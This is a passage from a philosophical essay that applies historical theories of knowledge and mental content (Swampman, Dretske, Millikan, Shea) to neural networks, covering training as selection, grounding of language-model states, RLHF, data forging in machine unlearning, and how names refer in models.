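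Graham defends the role of history with an example in which aliens put an ordinary woman's brain in a vat and feed it false experiences. Almost all her perceptual beliefs are now false, so her perception is no longer reliable, but the beliefs still seem justified. Graham can explain why, because her brain is working in the way that used to give her true beliefs. A theory based only on her current reliability cannot explain this. But the example supports a role for history in justification rather than directly in knowledge, because the woman's false beliefs are not knowledge on any theory.

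On the "organizational" theory that Graham now prefers, Swampman can acquire functions by staying alive. A part has the function of doing something if doing it in the past helped maintain the organism and the part is still there partly for that reason. Swampman's heart pumps blood, which keeps him alive, and his living body keeps repairing his heart. If seeing accurately helps maintain him in the same way, his visual system also acquires a function. Like Millikan, Graham allows trial-and-error learning to supply functions, so Frank's years of education are no problem for the theory.

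Graham argues that Swampman has no warranted beliefs at his first moment. He has not reasoned his way to any conclusions or learned anything from other people. Even if he is facing a red ball and believes it is there, no light from the ball has yet entered his eyes, so his belief does not come from seeing it. Graham is right about this, but it doesn't support his theory over Goldman's, which has the same result.

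The two theories differ about the period after Swampman has begun to see things but before his eyes have a function. Graham thinks our intuitions about this period are, or should be, uncertain. He also argues that any creature that has been around long enough to have beliefs has been around long enough to have functions. That argument relies on a historical account of content. If Swampman has beliefs from the start, Graham has to say that Swampman doesn't know a cup is there when he sees it at noon but does know when he sees it again in the evening, although his eyes and brain have worked in the same way both times.

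These new functions don't help Swampman's belief about Paris count as knowledge either. By the evening his memory may have the function of preserving true beliefs, but no process with a function produced this belief. Like Goldman, Graham should say that Swampman has to learn it again.

### Billy and Zork

In 2016 Boyce and Moon, in *In Defense of Proper Functionalism*, questioned the intuition behind Sosa's objection. They think Swampman seems to have knowledge because we assume a general principle:

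*If a belief is warranted for one creature, and another creature comes to hold it in the same way and in relevantly similar surroundings, it is warranted for the other creature too.*

By four months, babies can predict where a moving object will reappear after it passes behind something, and they seem to know, without having learned it, that the hidden object still exists. In Boyce and Moon's counterexample, an infant named Billy has a genetic defect that makes him believe a red ball has ceased to exist when it goes behind a screen. Boyce and Moon think that he would not know this even if his belief were true because the experimenters had hidden a laser there to destroy red objects.

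Zork is an infant on a planet where red balls pop into existence, then vanish as soon as any observer stops watching. He sees one go behind a screen and, without having learned to, believes that it no longer exists. This response is as natural for his species as the opposite response is for ours. So if normal human infants know that hidden balls still exist, Zork knows that this one does not.

Now suppose aliens take Billy to Zork's planet, where the two infants watch the same ball go behind the same screen. Both believe, correctly, that it has gone, and the physical processes that produce their beliefs are exactly alike. Boyce and Moon conclude that Zork knows and Billy doesn't, so the principle is false. The example is also a problem for Sosa, who has to explain why Zork's belief shows a competence and Billy's does not.

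A committed reliabilist could reply that Billy does know, at least once he lives on a planet where his response is reliable. But if Boyce and Moon are right that he doesn't, the case is strong evidence that knowledge depends on history. The infants have the same surroundings and the same relevant processes in their brains, so the difference in whether they know seems to come from how they acquired their responses.

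The case is less damaging to the objection about Swampman. Boyce and Moon argue only that we have lost our reason for thinking he has knowledge. But Billy is defective by the standards of his species, and Swampman can't be defective in this way because he has no species. A narrower principle that excluded defective creatures would not apply to Billy and would still support Swampman's knowledge of the cup.

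Even that principle may exclude too much. Richard Feldman imagines Igor, whose makers accidentally built him to jump to conclusions from single examples. A brain lesion then causes him to look for several examples first. Igor is not working as his makers designed him to, but the conclusions he now reaches seem good.

The original principle does not support the claim that Swampman knows that Paris is in France. It applies only when two creatures come to hold a belief in the same way, and lightning produced Swampman's belief but not Davidson's.

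### History for content and history for knowledge

A belief's history can affect whether it is knowledge even if it doesn't affect the belief's content. Suppose one woman learned from a good atlas that Paris is in France. Another read it on a website where most entries are invented. She believes whatever she reads there, but by luck the few pages she read were correct. Both women have forgotten their source, and their brains are now exactly alike. On a history-free account of content, they have the same belief. On Goldman's theory, only the first woman's belief can be knowledge, because an unreliable process produced the second woman's.

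This verdict depends on what "reliable" means. Goldman left open whether it refers to how often a process actually produces true beliefs or how often it would do so in realistic circumstances. The second woman's method has never yet given her a false belief, so it is unreliable only in the latter sense.

History could also determine what a state is about without determining whether a true belief counts as knowledge. Suppose that a state can be about elms only if past learning connected it with elms. One man learned to recognise elms from a botanist, and another from a neighbour who often pointed at the wrong tree. Both ended up with a state that is about elms, and both now identify elms equally well. If knowledge requires only a true belief and present reliability, both men know when they are looking at an elm, even though one had a worse teacher. An accidental duplicate of either man would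 not know this, but only because he would have no beliefs about elms.

The table applies the theories to the belief that Paris is in France, assuming that both duplicates have it. The second duplicate is a copy of the woman who used the bad website. The table also assumes that copying preserves the history of her beliefs and faculties, much as memory would.

| Theory | Does a duplicate with no past know it at first? | Does a copy of the woman with the bad source know it? |
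|---|---|---|
| Historical reliabilism (Goldman) | No, because no reliable process produced the belief | No, because an unreliable process produced the original belief |
| Present reliability | Yes, if memory for facts counts as a separate faculty | Yes, because her stored facts about geography are true |
| Safety, if the method includes the belief's origin | No | No |
| Safety, if the method is only present recall | Yes | Yes |
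| Proper functionalism (Plantinga) | No, unless a design plan can arise by chance | No, because the circumstances in which she learned it were unfavourable |
| Warrant from a short history (Graham) | No, and he would have to learn it again | No, if knowledge requires the grade that includes safety |

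## Does training give a model the right kind of history?

Unlike Swampman, a trained network has a past, but the historical theories require a particular kind of past. On these theories, states inside the network have content only if some process kept them because of what they did. The main process in training is gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights to reduce error. Philosophers developed the historical theories for animals, and it is not obvious that gradient descent gives a network the kind of past that evolution and learning give a frog.

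### Gradient descent as selection

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training does give a model the right kind of history. Weight settings that reduce error tend to survive training, much as traits that increase fitness tend to survive in a species. The main difference they see is that mutations are random, while training moves the weights towards lower error. They don't think this matters, because evolution and training both provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

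Besides random variation, training also lacks a reproducing population. Natural selection requires some organisms to leave more offspring than others, but an ordinary training run has a single network, which doesn't reproduce or compete with other networks. Each update replaces a weight's value with a slightly different one rather than selecting between two existing values, so it is a little odd to say that any value survived.

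The lack of reproduction may not be a serious problem, because Garson's looser notion of selection requires retention but not copying. Retention alone would be too broad a criterion, though. Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones because they resist the waves, but resisting waves is not the function of their hardness. Garson therefore also requires a population whose members affect each other's chances of lasting, as competing connections in the brain do.

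Something similar can happen inside one network. Take an output that gives the probability of some outcome, and suppose that several internal states feed into it, each through its own weight. With a common measure of error, each update follows this rule:

*change in the weight from a state = η × (y − p) × h*

Here *h* is how active the state was, *p* is the probability the network gave to the outcome, *y* is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, and η is a small constant. An active state gains influence when the probability should have been higher and loses it when the probability should have been lower. This is close to Dretske's idea of recruitment, in which a state comes to control a movement because of what it indicated.

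The states also compete, because they all share the factor (*y* − *p*). If the network gives a probability of 0.5 to an outcome that occurs, the factor is 0.5 and every active state gains. Once one state has raised the probability to 0.99, the factor is only 0.01, and another state that would have been just as useful gains one-fiftieth as much.

Many training runs also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it back up. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues in which a network learned modular addition, or addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At first the network memorised its training examples and got most new sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data it had developed a general method, and it then lost the parts that had stored the examples. Training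 had kept one way of getting the answers and removed another, which fits Garson's account fairly well, although it is a stretch to call the parts of a network a population.

Some historical theories don't require a population. For Shea, learning from feedback is enough, and Dretske requires only that learning gave a state its control over behaviour. Millikan allows learning by trial and error to create proper functions. Gradient descent isn't quite trial and error, because the program calculates which change will help instead of trying several. In both cases, though, a response is there because of its effect on success. Neander's 1991 definition, however, mentions genes and ancestors, so no training run could satisfy it.

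By-products are a bigger problem. Each update changes a huge number of weights at once, so a state may develop only because it was tied to something useful, as a heart's thump is tied to its pumping. Other features may be left over from the random starting values because nothing in training pushed against them. So even if gradient descent is selection, a state in the finished network need not have a function. To show that it has one, we would need evidence that the state reduced error during training and lasted for that reason. Copies of the weights saved at different stages of training could provide this evidence, but the finished weights alone could not, because they show only what the state does now.

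### Two conditions for being about the world

Selection could give a state a function without making the state about anything beyond the network's data. This worry is pressing for large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, these models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text.

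Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, compare a language model to a person in an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. The person knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, so looking up a sign leads only to more signs. A language model similarly turns tokens into vectors (long lists of numbers), and those into further vectors. We can ask whether any of these vectors is about uranium or elections, or whether they are all only about text.

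Connecting a model's states for words to its states for images would not answer this, because we could ask the same question about the states for images. What matters is what Coelho Mollo and Millière call referential grounding, the connection between a state and the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them about this, while maintaining that the problem remains unsolved. The published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions, which in outline are:

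*An internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying this information.*

The information can come through other people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have read or heard about it from people who have. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model is a further link in the same chain. Williams raises the difficulty that people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. The word "coconut" in a message is therefore poor evidence that there is a coconut near the writer. This matters less for lasting facts. A travel guide written in Lima can still carry information about where Oslo is.

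The requirement of a selection history is harder to meet. In pre-training, the program compares the model's prediction with the next token in the text, whether or not the text is true. The obvious function of the model's states is therefore to help predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this as the "proximate" function and look for an "ultimate" function that depends on how the world is.

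### Learning from people's preferences

Their main argument relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which happens after pre-training. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank them by standards such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rank any answer. The language model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

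Suppose a model gives two answers, one placing Nairobi north of the equator and the other correctly placing it south. Raters who care about truth should prefer the second answer, and training will strengthen whatever internal states led to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such states acquire the function of carrying information about the world. If one of these states later leads the model to place Nairobi north of the equator, it has failed to perform this function and so misrepresents. The model need not be very accurate, because a state can have a function that it often fails to perform.

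But raters can only reward what they believe to be true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning (further training of this kind) redirects a model's states towards human beliefs rather than the world. If most raters thought Nairobi was in the north, training would favour that answer.

Shea requires explanations to be direct, which led him to say that the frog's cells represent food. This requirement seems to support the objection. The link between a model's state and the raters' beliefs directly explains why the model's answers scored well, whereas the link between that state and Nairobi's actual position explains this only if we add that the raters are usually right.

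But this objection may prove too much, since it would also imply that a child who learns capitals from a teacher's praise represents only the teacher's opinions. What the model represents may depend on how the raters work. If they check each claim in an atlas, they would have ranked the answers differently had Nairobi been somewhere else, so its location helps explain what training kept. If they just choose whichever answer sounds right to them, training selects for that instead.

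Human opinion matters less when the feedback comes from the results of an action. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with records of a robot's movements. They argue that some states in such a model last because they help it choose actions that succeed.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, giving a language model a robot body does not by itself connect the model's states to the world. In a system called SayCan, a language model broke instructions down into steps for a robot to carry out, but the robot's successes and failures never changed the model's weights, so they think the robot did nothing to make that connection. For a similar reason, they think a model trained only to match pictures with captions is a poor candidate for referring to anything beyond its data.

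### What pre-training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A model that keeps track of the situation can use its limited capacity better than one that memorises sentences, so training will tend to favour it. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise argue that representing the world can be a means of predicting the next word.

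The usual evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They trained probes, which are separate small networks, to identify what was on each of the 64 squares from the model's activations (the temporary values it computes as it processes a game). The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When researchers edited the activations to change the owner of a piece, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. When the researchers left every game that started with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the model still predicted moves well in those games.

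These results show that the model uses states that match the board, and the match plausibly explains why training kept them. But the results don't show that the states are about a board rather than about text. In Othello, the list of moves determines the position, so any state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated property of the list. To tell which one the states are about, we need an example where what people write can differ from how things are.

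Williams, who uses training history to decide what counts as success, gives an example. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while few people hear about it. A language model trained before the move still completes "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". It fails if its task is to give the true answer, but succeeds if its task is to produce the most likely next word, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

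Williams argues that a model's training determines which task it has. Pre-training rewards likely continuations whether or not they are true, so a model that has only been pre-trained has the task of predicting text. Fine-tuning on human feedback can reject an answer because it is false, so a fine-tuned model can have the task of answering truthfully. The same answer could therefore be wrong for one model but not for another.

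This doesn't settle what each state inside the model represents. Williams points out that a model whose only task is to predict text might do so by representing the world. To continue a passage by a writer who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer to fit the writer's mistakes. Or it might rely only on which words tend to occur together.

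### The northern hemisphere

Suppose researchers find a state N in a language model that has only been pre-trained. N is usually high when the text names a city in the northern hemisphere and low when it names one in the southern hemisphere. The training text included sentences like "In Oslo, December is cold" and "In Melbourne, December is hot". Because N was high for Oslo and raised the probability of "cold", updates strengthened N's influence. N helped predict words in the same way in sentences about long June evenings and the Pole Star.

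Suppose that N is also high for Nairobi. If N means that a city is north of the equator, this is an error. If N means that a city's name tends to occur with a certain group of words, it is an error only if "Nairobi" doesn't tend to occur with those words. We can't say whether N misrepresents anything until we know which it means.

The case for text is that the training program only compared predicted tokens with actual ones and never used Oslo's latitude. If every book had put Oslo in Australia, N would have been low for Oslo and the model would have predicted those books just as well. Shea's requirement also seems to favour text, because N's match with patterns of words directly explains the model's success at prediction, whereas its match with latitude explains that success only if we add that latitude affects what people write. The frog is different because food itself kept its ancestors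 alive, while Oslo's latitude affected the model only through text.

On the other hand, it is hard to explain without mentioning latitude why a single state helps with so many kinds of sentence. Cold Decembers, long June evenings and the Pole Star have little in common as words, but they appear together in writing about Oslo, Toronto and Beijing because of where those cities are. Something's function can also be only a means to what selection rewards, as the heart's function is to pump blood. Similarly, N's particular contribution to predicting text could be to track where cities are.

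This is a good reply if N makes that contribution, and Williams proposes a way to find out. Suppose that latitude and word patterns agree for 950 of the 1,000 cities the model handles, and disagree for 50 cities near the equator. Researchers could edit the model's activations so that N fits the true positions of those 50 cities more closely, and measure how well the model predicts text about them. They could then undo that edit, make N fit the word patterns more closely, and measure again. If the model predicts better when N fits the true positions, this suggests that it relies on N's match with the world. Researchers should score the predictions by how much probability the model gives to the words people actually wrote, not by whether its answers are true, because it was trained only to predict text. To show that the same match explains why training kept N, they would also have to repeat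 the test on copies of the model saved earlier in training.

None of the studies that Williams reviews did quite this experiment. In 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two language models, then pushed the activations away from the correct values. The models' answers about which country a city was in became much less accurate. However, the models had only been pre-trained, and the researchers scored them on true answers rather than likely ones. They also didn't test whether disturbing a match with word patterns would have reduced accuracy as much.

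More recent results count against the simplest version of the view that such states are only about text. Goldstein and Levinstein report work from 2025 by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, turns an input into an output. They found that the same internal features respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese, and that separate machinery for each language handles only the last step of putting the answer into words. Features like these can't just track which words occur together in one language. But they could still track what people write in all three, since writers in each language mostly agree on facts such as where Oslo is.

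Perhaps neither description captures N's content. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly "alien", because training and human life reward such different things. If N mostly helped with sentences about the weather, it might mean something like "has its winter around December". Nairobi has no real winter, so a high value for Nairobi might be a mistake even if the city were a few kilometres north of the equator. In that case, "northern hemisphere" would just be the nearest label the researchers had.

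For a model with only pre-training, we have to answer the question separately for each state, and the answer depends on why training kept that state. Preference training adds a reason to expect some states to be about the world, but that reason is weaker when the raters had less access to the facts.

### Meaningful words without thoughts

Even if N is only about text, the sentence "Nairobi is south of the equator" on a user's screen may still be about Nairobi. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that we should separate the question of what a model's outputs mean from the question of whether the model has thoughts. The two questions are also separate for people. Goldstein and Levinstein mention someone who knows no French but can read French sentences aloud. That person plainly has beliefs, whatever we say about the sentences.

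Grindrod starts from cases that seem to lack meaning. An ant crawling across a beach might happen to trace a sentence about Nero, but it would not have used the words to say anything. Sceptics compare language models to the ant, or to a parrot that repeats sounds. Grindrod thinks the comparison fails because words get their meaning from an existing language, and its users don't have to supply that meaning from their own minds.

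Grindrod supports this with two theories of linguistic meaning. Gareth Evans distinguished people who know the bearer of a name, and so keep the practice of using it going, from people who pick up the name from others. On his theory, a language model can use "Nairobi" meaningfully in the way the second group does, but it can't join the first. On Millikan's theory, a word has a function because speakers keep reproducing it for what it does, and hearts have functions for a similar reason. A model trained on text produces words because people used them before, so it seems to continue this history. The ant's marks don't continue it, and at first Swampman's words don't either.

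This is a plausible account of what a model's sentences mean, and it makes their meaning depend on history without requiring any state like N to be about the world. But because it doesn't require such a state, we can learn little from it about what the model knows. A parrot could learn a true sentence about Nairobi from a geographer, and a listener could learn where Nairobi is from the parrot, even if nothing in the parrot represented Nairobi.

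### Conversations after training

Developers usually stop changing a model's weights when they release it, so conversations with users don't change the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an objection based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that a believer must be able to change a belief in response to strong evidence against it. On this view, if nothing in a released model can change, it has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model's activations do change during a conversation, and that it can adapt to examples and corrections in the text. They allow that the weights may store lasting representations that no evidence can alter, while the activations make up temporary beliefs that respond to evidence.

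This adaptation adds to the model's history in the relevant sense only if it involves something like selection. Suppose a user corrects the model by writing that Nairobi is south of the equator, and the model later answers a question about Nairobi correctly. The correction is still in the text the model is processing, and that may fully explain the correct answer. If so, no state has lasted because it led to a good answer, so nothing like selection has taken place.

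Learning from a series of examples is a better candidate. In an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model several colour words and the numbers that specify those colours on a screen, and the model then produced good numbers for colours outside the examples. Other researchers have found that some networks process such examples in a way that resembles gradient descent, but in the activations instead of the weights. A network that does this may briefly keep a way of answering because it fits the examples, and Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that its states can then have a function that depends on the world. The function would disappear when the conversation ended.

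A historical theorist could also explain these brief functions without counting anything in the conversation as selection. If training selected a mechanism for adapting to examples, the states that mechanism produces in a conversation could have derived functions, as a chameleon's new skin pattern does. These functions would still depend on history, mostly the history that produced the weights.

Some systems now combine a language model with a separate memory that lasts between conversations. If such a system keeps the notes that helped it complete earlier tasks and deletes the others, its notes have a selection history of their own. Two systems with identical weights could then have notes with different functions.

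## Can different training runs end in the same weights, and would the models know the same things?

Two training runs can change a model in exactly the same way even if they use different data. A model with one weight is enough to show this. Suppose the model predicts y by multiplying x by a weight w, and the training program measures error by squaring the difference between wx and the correct y. The gradient, or slope of this error with respect to w, is 2x(wx − y). With a step size of 0.1, each update is:

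*new w = w − 0.1 × 2x(wx − y)*

The weight w starts at 0. Training on the example (1, 2), in which y should be 2 when x is 1, gives a gradient of 2 × 1 × (0 − 2) = −4, so w moves to 0.4. Training on (2, 1) instead, also from w = 0, gives 2 × 2 × (0 − 1) = −4, so w also moves to 0.4. But the two examples suggest different relations between x and y, since (1, 2) lies on the line y = 2x and (2, 1) on y = 0.5x.

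At the next step, using (1, 2) again gives a gradient of −3.2 and moves w to 0.72. Using (2, 1) again would move w only to 0.48, but (2, 1.6) gives 2 × 2 × (0.8 − 1.6) = −3.2 and also moves w to 0.72. So a run that uses (1, 2) twice and a run that uses (2, 1) and then (2, 1.6) go through exactly the same weights.

If both runs stop at 0.72, that weight is much too low for the data (1, 2), which a weight of 2 would fit perfectly, and slightly too high for the other data, which a weight of 0.65 would fit best. You can't tell from the weight alone whether it is too low or too high.

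The two sets of data can't keep disagreeing like this if training continues. An example with x = 2 changes w by the same amount as (1, 2) only if y = 1.5w + 1. As w approaches 2, y approaches 4, and (2, 4) lies on the same line as (1, 2). More generally, if two finished models have the same weights and each fits its own data well, the same function fits both sets of data well. So even if the runs used different examples, they can't have ended up supporting very different predictions about those examples.

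Real training programs usually average the gradient over a batch, which makes it easier for different data to have the same effect. In the one-weight model, a batch containing (1, 1) and (1, 3) has an average gradient of 2(w − 2), which equals the gradient for (1, 2) whatever w is.

### Forging

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, studied this in real networks. They began with a training log that records the weights at each step and the batch used for the next update. Anyone with the log can repeat a step and measure the distance between the weights they get and the next weights in the log. The log is valid if this distance never exceeds a small tolerance, ε. For a given starting point and update rule, their definition is in outline:

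*Dataset D′ forges dataset D if, in any exact log from D, batches from D′ could replace the original batches, with the recorded weights unchanged, and the log would still be valid within ε.*

With a tolerance of zero, two datasets forge each other if and only if they can produce exactly the same sequences of weights. With a small positive tolerance, forging is often possible because each update is an average over a batch. The average updates from two large batches drawn from the same source tend to be close to the overall average, and therefore to each other. Thudi and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that the chance of a batch's update being ε or more from the overall average is at most σ²/(bε²). Here *b* is the number of examples in the batch and σ² measures how much the updates from single examples vary. If σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, the chance is at most 10 per cent for a batch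 of 1,000 and at most 1 per cent for a batch of 10,000.

They tested the idea on LeNet-5, a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. In each trial they chose an image, picked a training step that had used it, and looked for a batch without that image that would give nearly the same update. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights were about a millionth away from the originals. When the replacement images all had to come from a set of 1,000, about a sixtieth of the data, the distance was still less than one ten-thousandth.

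The researchers were interested in machine unlearning, which means removing the effect of some data from a trained model. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a model may have learned from that data. The developer can retrain the model from scratch without the data, but this takes a lot of compute. Adjusting the existing weights until they are close to what retraining would have produced takes less.

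Thudi and colleagues argue that unlearning can't be defined by how close a model's weights are to retrained weights. If training without someone's data could have produced the model's existing weights, the model would count as having unlearned the data before anyone changed it. Keeping a training log doesn't solve the problem, since the same sequence of weights may also fit a different set of batches. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure. The most a developer can show is that it carried out a certain procedure, and only if outsiders can check this. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops such a check using zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data used.

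They draw a similar conclusion about blame. If a model treats a group of people unfairly, nobody can tell from the weights alone which training examples caused this, because other examples might have led to the same weights.

Unlearning is like Davidson's sunburn in that it depends on history. A developer may have trained a model on a certain photograph even if the model could have reached the same weights without it.

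### Near matches

Forging does not by itself produce duplicates. A forged log uses the original run's weights at every step, so small mismatches don't accumulate. If someone trained a model on the replacement batches, each mismatch would carry over into the next step and the weights could drift apart from the original's. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proved that the final difference in weights stays smaller than the first mismatch in gradients under conditions that include a bowl-shaped error surface, which large networks generally don't have.

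Even the single steps match less well than they first seemed to. Repeating an honest training step doesn't always give exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers and may add them up in a different order. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured this variation in four fairly small networks trained on tables, images and text. At standard precision, it was never more than about a millionth. With settings that fixed the order of the calculations, repeating a step on the same hardware gave exactly the same weights.

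They then compared this variation with the mismatch from forging. When forging replaced every example in a batch, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times the largest ordinary variation at standard precision, and about 100 times in a less precise number format. When it replaced only one example, the mismatch ranged from close to ordinary variation to nearly 100,000 times larger. Replacing an example that the model already handles well changes little because that example has little effect on the weights.

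Suliman and colleagues point out that infinitely many batches might give exactly the same update if the examples could contain any numbers. But the pixels in an ordinary digital image are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and each image needs a definite label. They suspect that finding a batch that gives exactly the same update within these limits may be infeasible even for simple models.

Dixit and colleagues show how rare suitable replacements are. In the one-weight model at w = 0, an example has the same effect as (1, 2) whenever x times y is 2. These examples form a curve, which has no area, and allowing a small tolerance widens it into a thin strip. A matching example can be far from the original, since (100, 0.02) is also on the curve. For linear regression and simple networks, Dixit and colleagues found that the volume of the matching set shrinks roughly in proportion to the tolerance.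 They also proved that it can shrink much faster in more general cases, and that matches remain rare even with large batches. Someone drawing data at random from a realistic source would therefore be very unlikely to find a close enough match.

Some examples may have no suitable replacement. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) could not construct valid alternative training histories for examples that were very unlike the rest of the data. They also proved a similar limit for linear models.

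These results make it unlikely that two large training runs on different data will happen to end in exactly the same weights. They do not weaken the conclusion that unlearning is a matter of procedure, because whether a developer used some data would be a fact about the past even if every dataset led to different weights. The weights would then be much better evidence of whether the developer had used the data.

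Training runs can also end in identical weights when their data comes from different sources. Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle from bricks lent by friends. If two friends lend identical bricks, the castle looks the same whichever friend's brick the builder uses. Likewise, two datasets can contain exactly the same numbers or words even if these came from different things in the world.

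### Parking fees and springs

Suppose a car park charges £1 for entry and £2 an hour, so a stay of x hours costs 2x + 1 pounds. Suppose also that a spring is 1 centimetre long and stretches 2 centimetres for each kilogram hung from it, so its length with x kilograms is 2x + 1 centimetres. One person records the fees for 1, 2 and 3 hours, and another measures the spring with 1, 2 and 3 kilograms. Both write down (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7).

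Each of them trains a model of the form y = wx + c, starting from w = 0 and c = 0 and using the examples in the same order. The calculations are the same at every step, so the models end up with exactly the same weights. After enough training, w is very close to 2 and c to 1.

Both models then give an output of about 21 when x is 10. Suppose the car park never charges more than £15 a day, but the spring does stretch to 21 centimetres. The output is wrong if it is about the fee and right if it is about the spring. A model with two weights is not a plausible candidate for having beliefs, but a theory of content for simple states should still determine whether it has made a mistake.

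A history-free theory gives no reason to treat the two files differently while they sit unused on a disk, because the weight w matches the hourly charge and the stretch per kilogram equally well. But if someone connected the model trained on fees to a set of scales and used it to predict the spring's length, a role theory that counts surroundings would imply that its weights were about the spring, as with the networks in the oil and water tanks.

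Historical theories seem to imply that one model is about fees and the other is about springs. But this case also raises the earlier question of whether a language model's states are about the world or only about text. Shea requires explanations to be direct, and each model's success seems to depend most directly on its match with a list of numbers, and the two lists are identical.

A historical theorist has two good replies. One is that the models' makers had different purposes, and Shea allows a system to get its tasks from design as well as from learning. The other works only if training measured error against the world. Suppose the training program had adjusted the first model whenever its predicted fee differed from what the car park actually charged. Those charges would then help to explain why training kept w close to 2, even if nobody had written them down correctly.

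The table shows what each theory implies about the two unused files and about the case where someone starts using the fees model for the spring. The entries are based on the assumption that the people who trained the models wanted them to predict fees and lengths.

| Theory | The two unused files | The fees model, once someone uses it for the spring |
|---|---|---|
| Role theory that counts surroundings | Neither is about fees rather than springs | About the spring |
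| Structural match without a task | Both match fees and springs equally | Still matches both equally |
| Structural match with tasks set by training (Williams) | One is about fees and the other about springs | About fees |
| Dretske | One is about fees and the other about springs, if an output counts as a movement | About fees until it learns something new |
| Shea | One is about fees and the other about springs, because of their makers' purposes | Probably about the spring, because the user has given it a new task |
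| Millikan | The same, if the makers' purposes give the models derived functions | Probably about the spring, if the user's purpose gives it a new derived function |
| Papineau | Not about anything yet, because no behaviour depends on the outputs | About the spring, if the outputs guide behaviour whose purpose depends on its length |
| Neander and Nanay | Not about anything, because both define functions for organisms | Not about anything |

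If Dretske is right, the user in the last column could get a correct length from an output that was really a false statement about a parking fee. One could consistently say that the model is still about fees and that the user supplies the connection with the spring, but this makes the model's content irrelevant to how anyone now uses it. Shea and Millikan can avoid this result because they let a recent purpose count as history, so their theories may give the same answer as a history-free theory as soon as someone puts the model to a new use.

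If the contents differ, the two models can't be said to know the same things, despite having identical weights. At x = 3, one model's output would mean that a stay costs £7, and the other's that a spring is 7 centimetres long. Both outputs would be true, but a price rise at the car park could make only the first false, and wear in the spring could make only the second false.

### One name and two people

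Names, unlike bare numbers, may inherit their reference from training texts. Suppose a cycling club near Lyon and another near Quebec each have a rider called Moreau, and each club correctly reports on its website, "Moreau won the spring race." Two developers train small language models on the same texts in the same order, except that one takes this sentence from the Lyon club and the other from the Quebec club. The words are the same, so if the starting weights and settings are also the same, the models end up identical.

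Both models now produce the sentence "Moreau won the spring race." If officials later disqualify the Lyon rider, is one model's sentence false while the other's is still true? This is like asking what "water" means on Earth and Twin Earth, except that both models trained on the same texts.

Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that language models can inherit the reference of names from their training texts. He relies on the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of names. According to this theory, after parents name a baby, the name passes from speaker to speaker, and someone far along the chain can use it to refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about them.

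Koch imagines Martha, who has been living in isolation and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist who says he was not born in the United States. This false claim is all she has heard about him, yet she can ask who Obama is or whether he is still alive, and her questions are about him. She has no description that fits Obama, so such a description can't be what connects her to him.

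Kripke also thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who likes the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, so this could be a serious objection. He replies that the intention matters only because it ensures continuity between earlier and later uses of the name. Training ensures this in a different way, by making the model use words as its training texts do.

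On this account, one model's "Moreau" refers to the Lyon rider and the other's refers to the Quebec rider. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give a similar argument but leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way. They point out that each of a model's training texts has a history that links its words to things, so the texts are more than bare strings of letters. That history can matter even if the model has no access to it.

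*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training uses texts only as evidence about which words tend to follow which. Someone could count how often "and" occurs in Kant's books without relying on what Kant meant. The article argues that a chatbot's sentences can still be true or false, because its designers intended it to give true answers. It adds that an accidental duplicate of a language model, never trained on human-written texts, would not provide truths.

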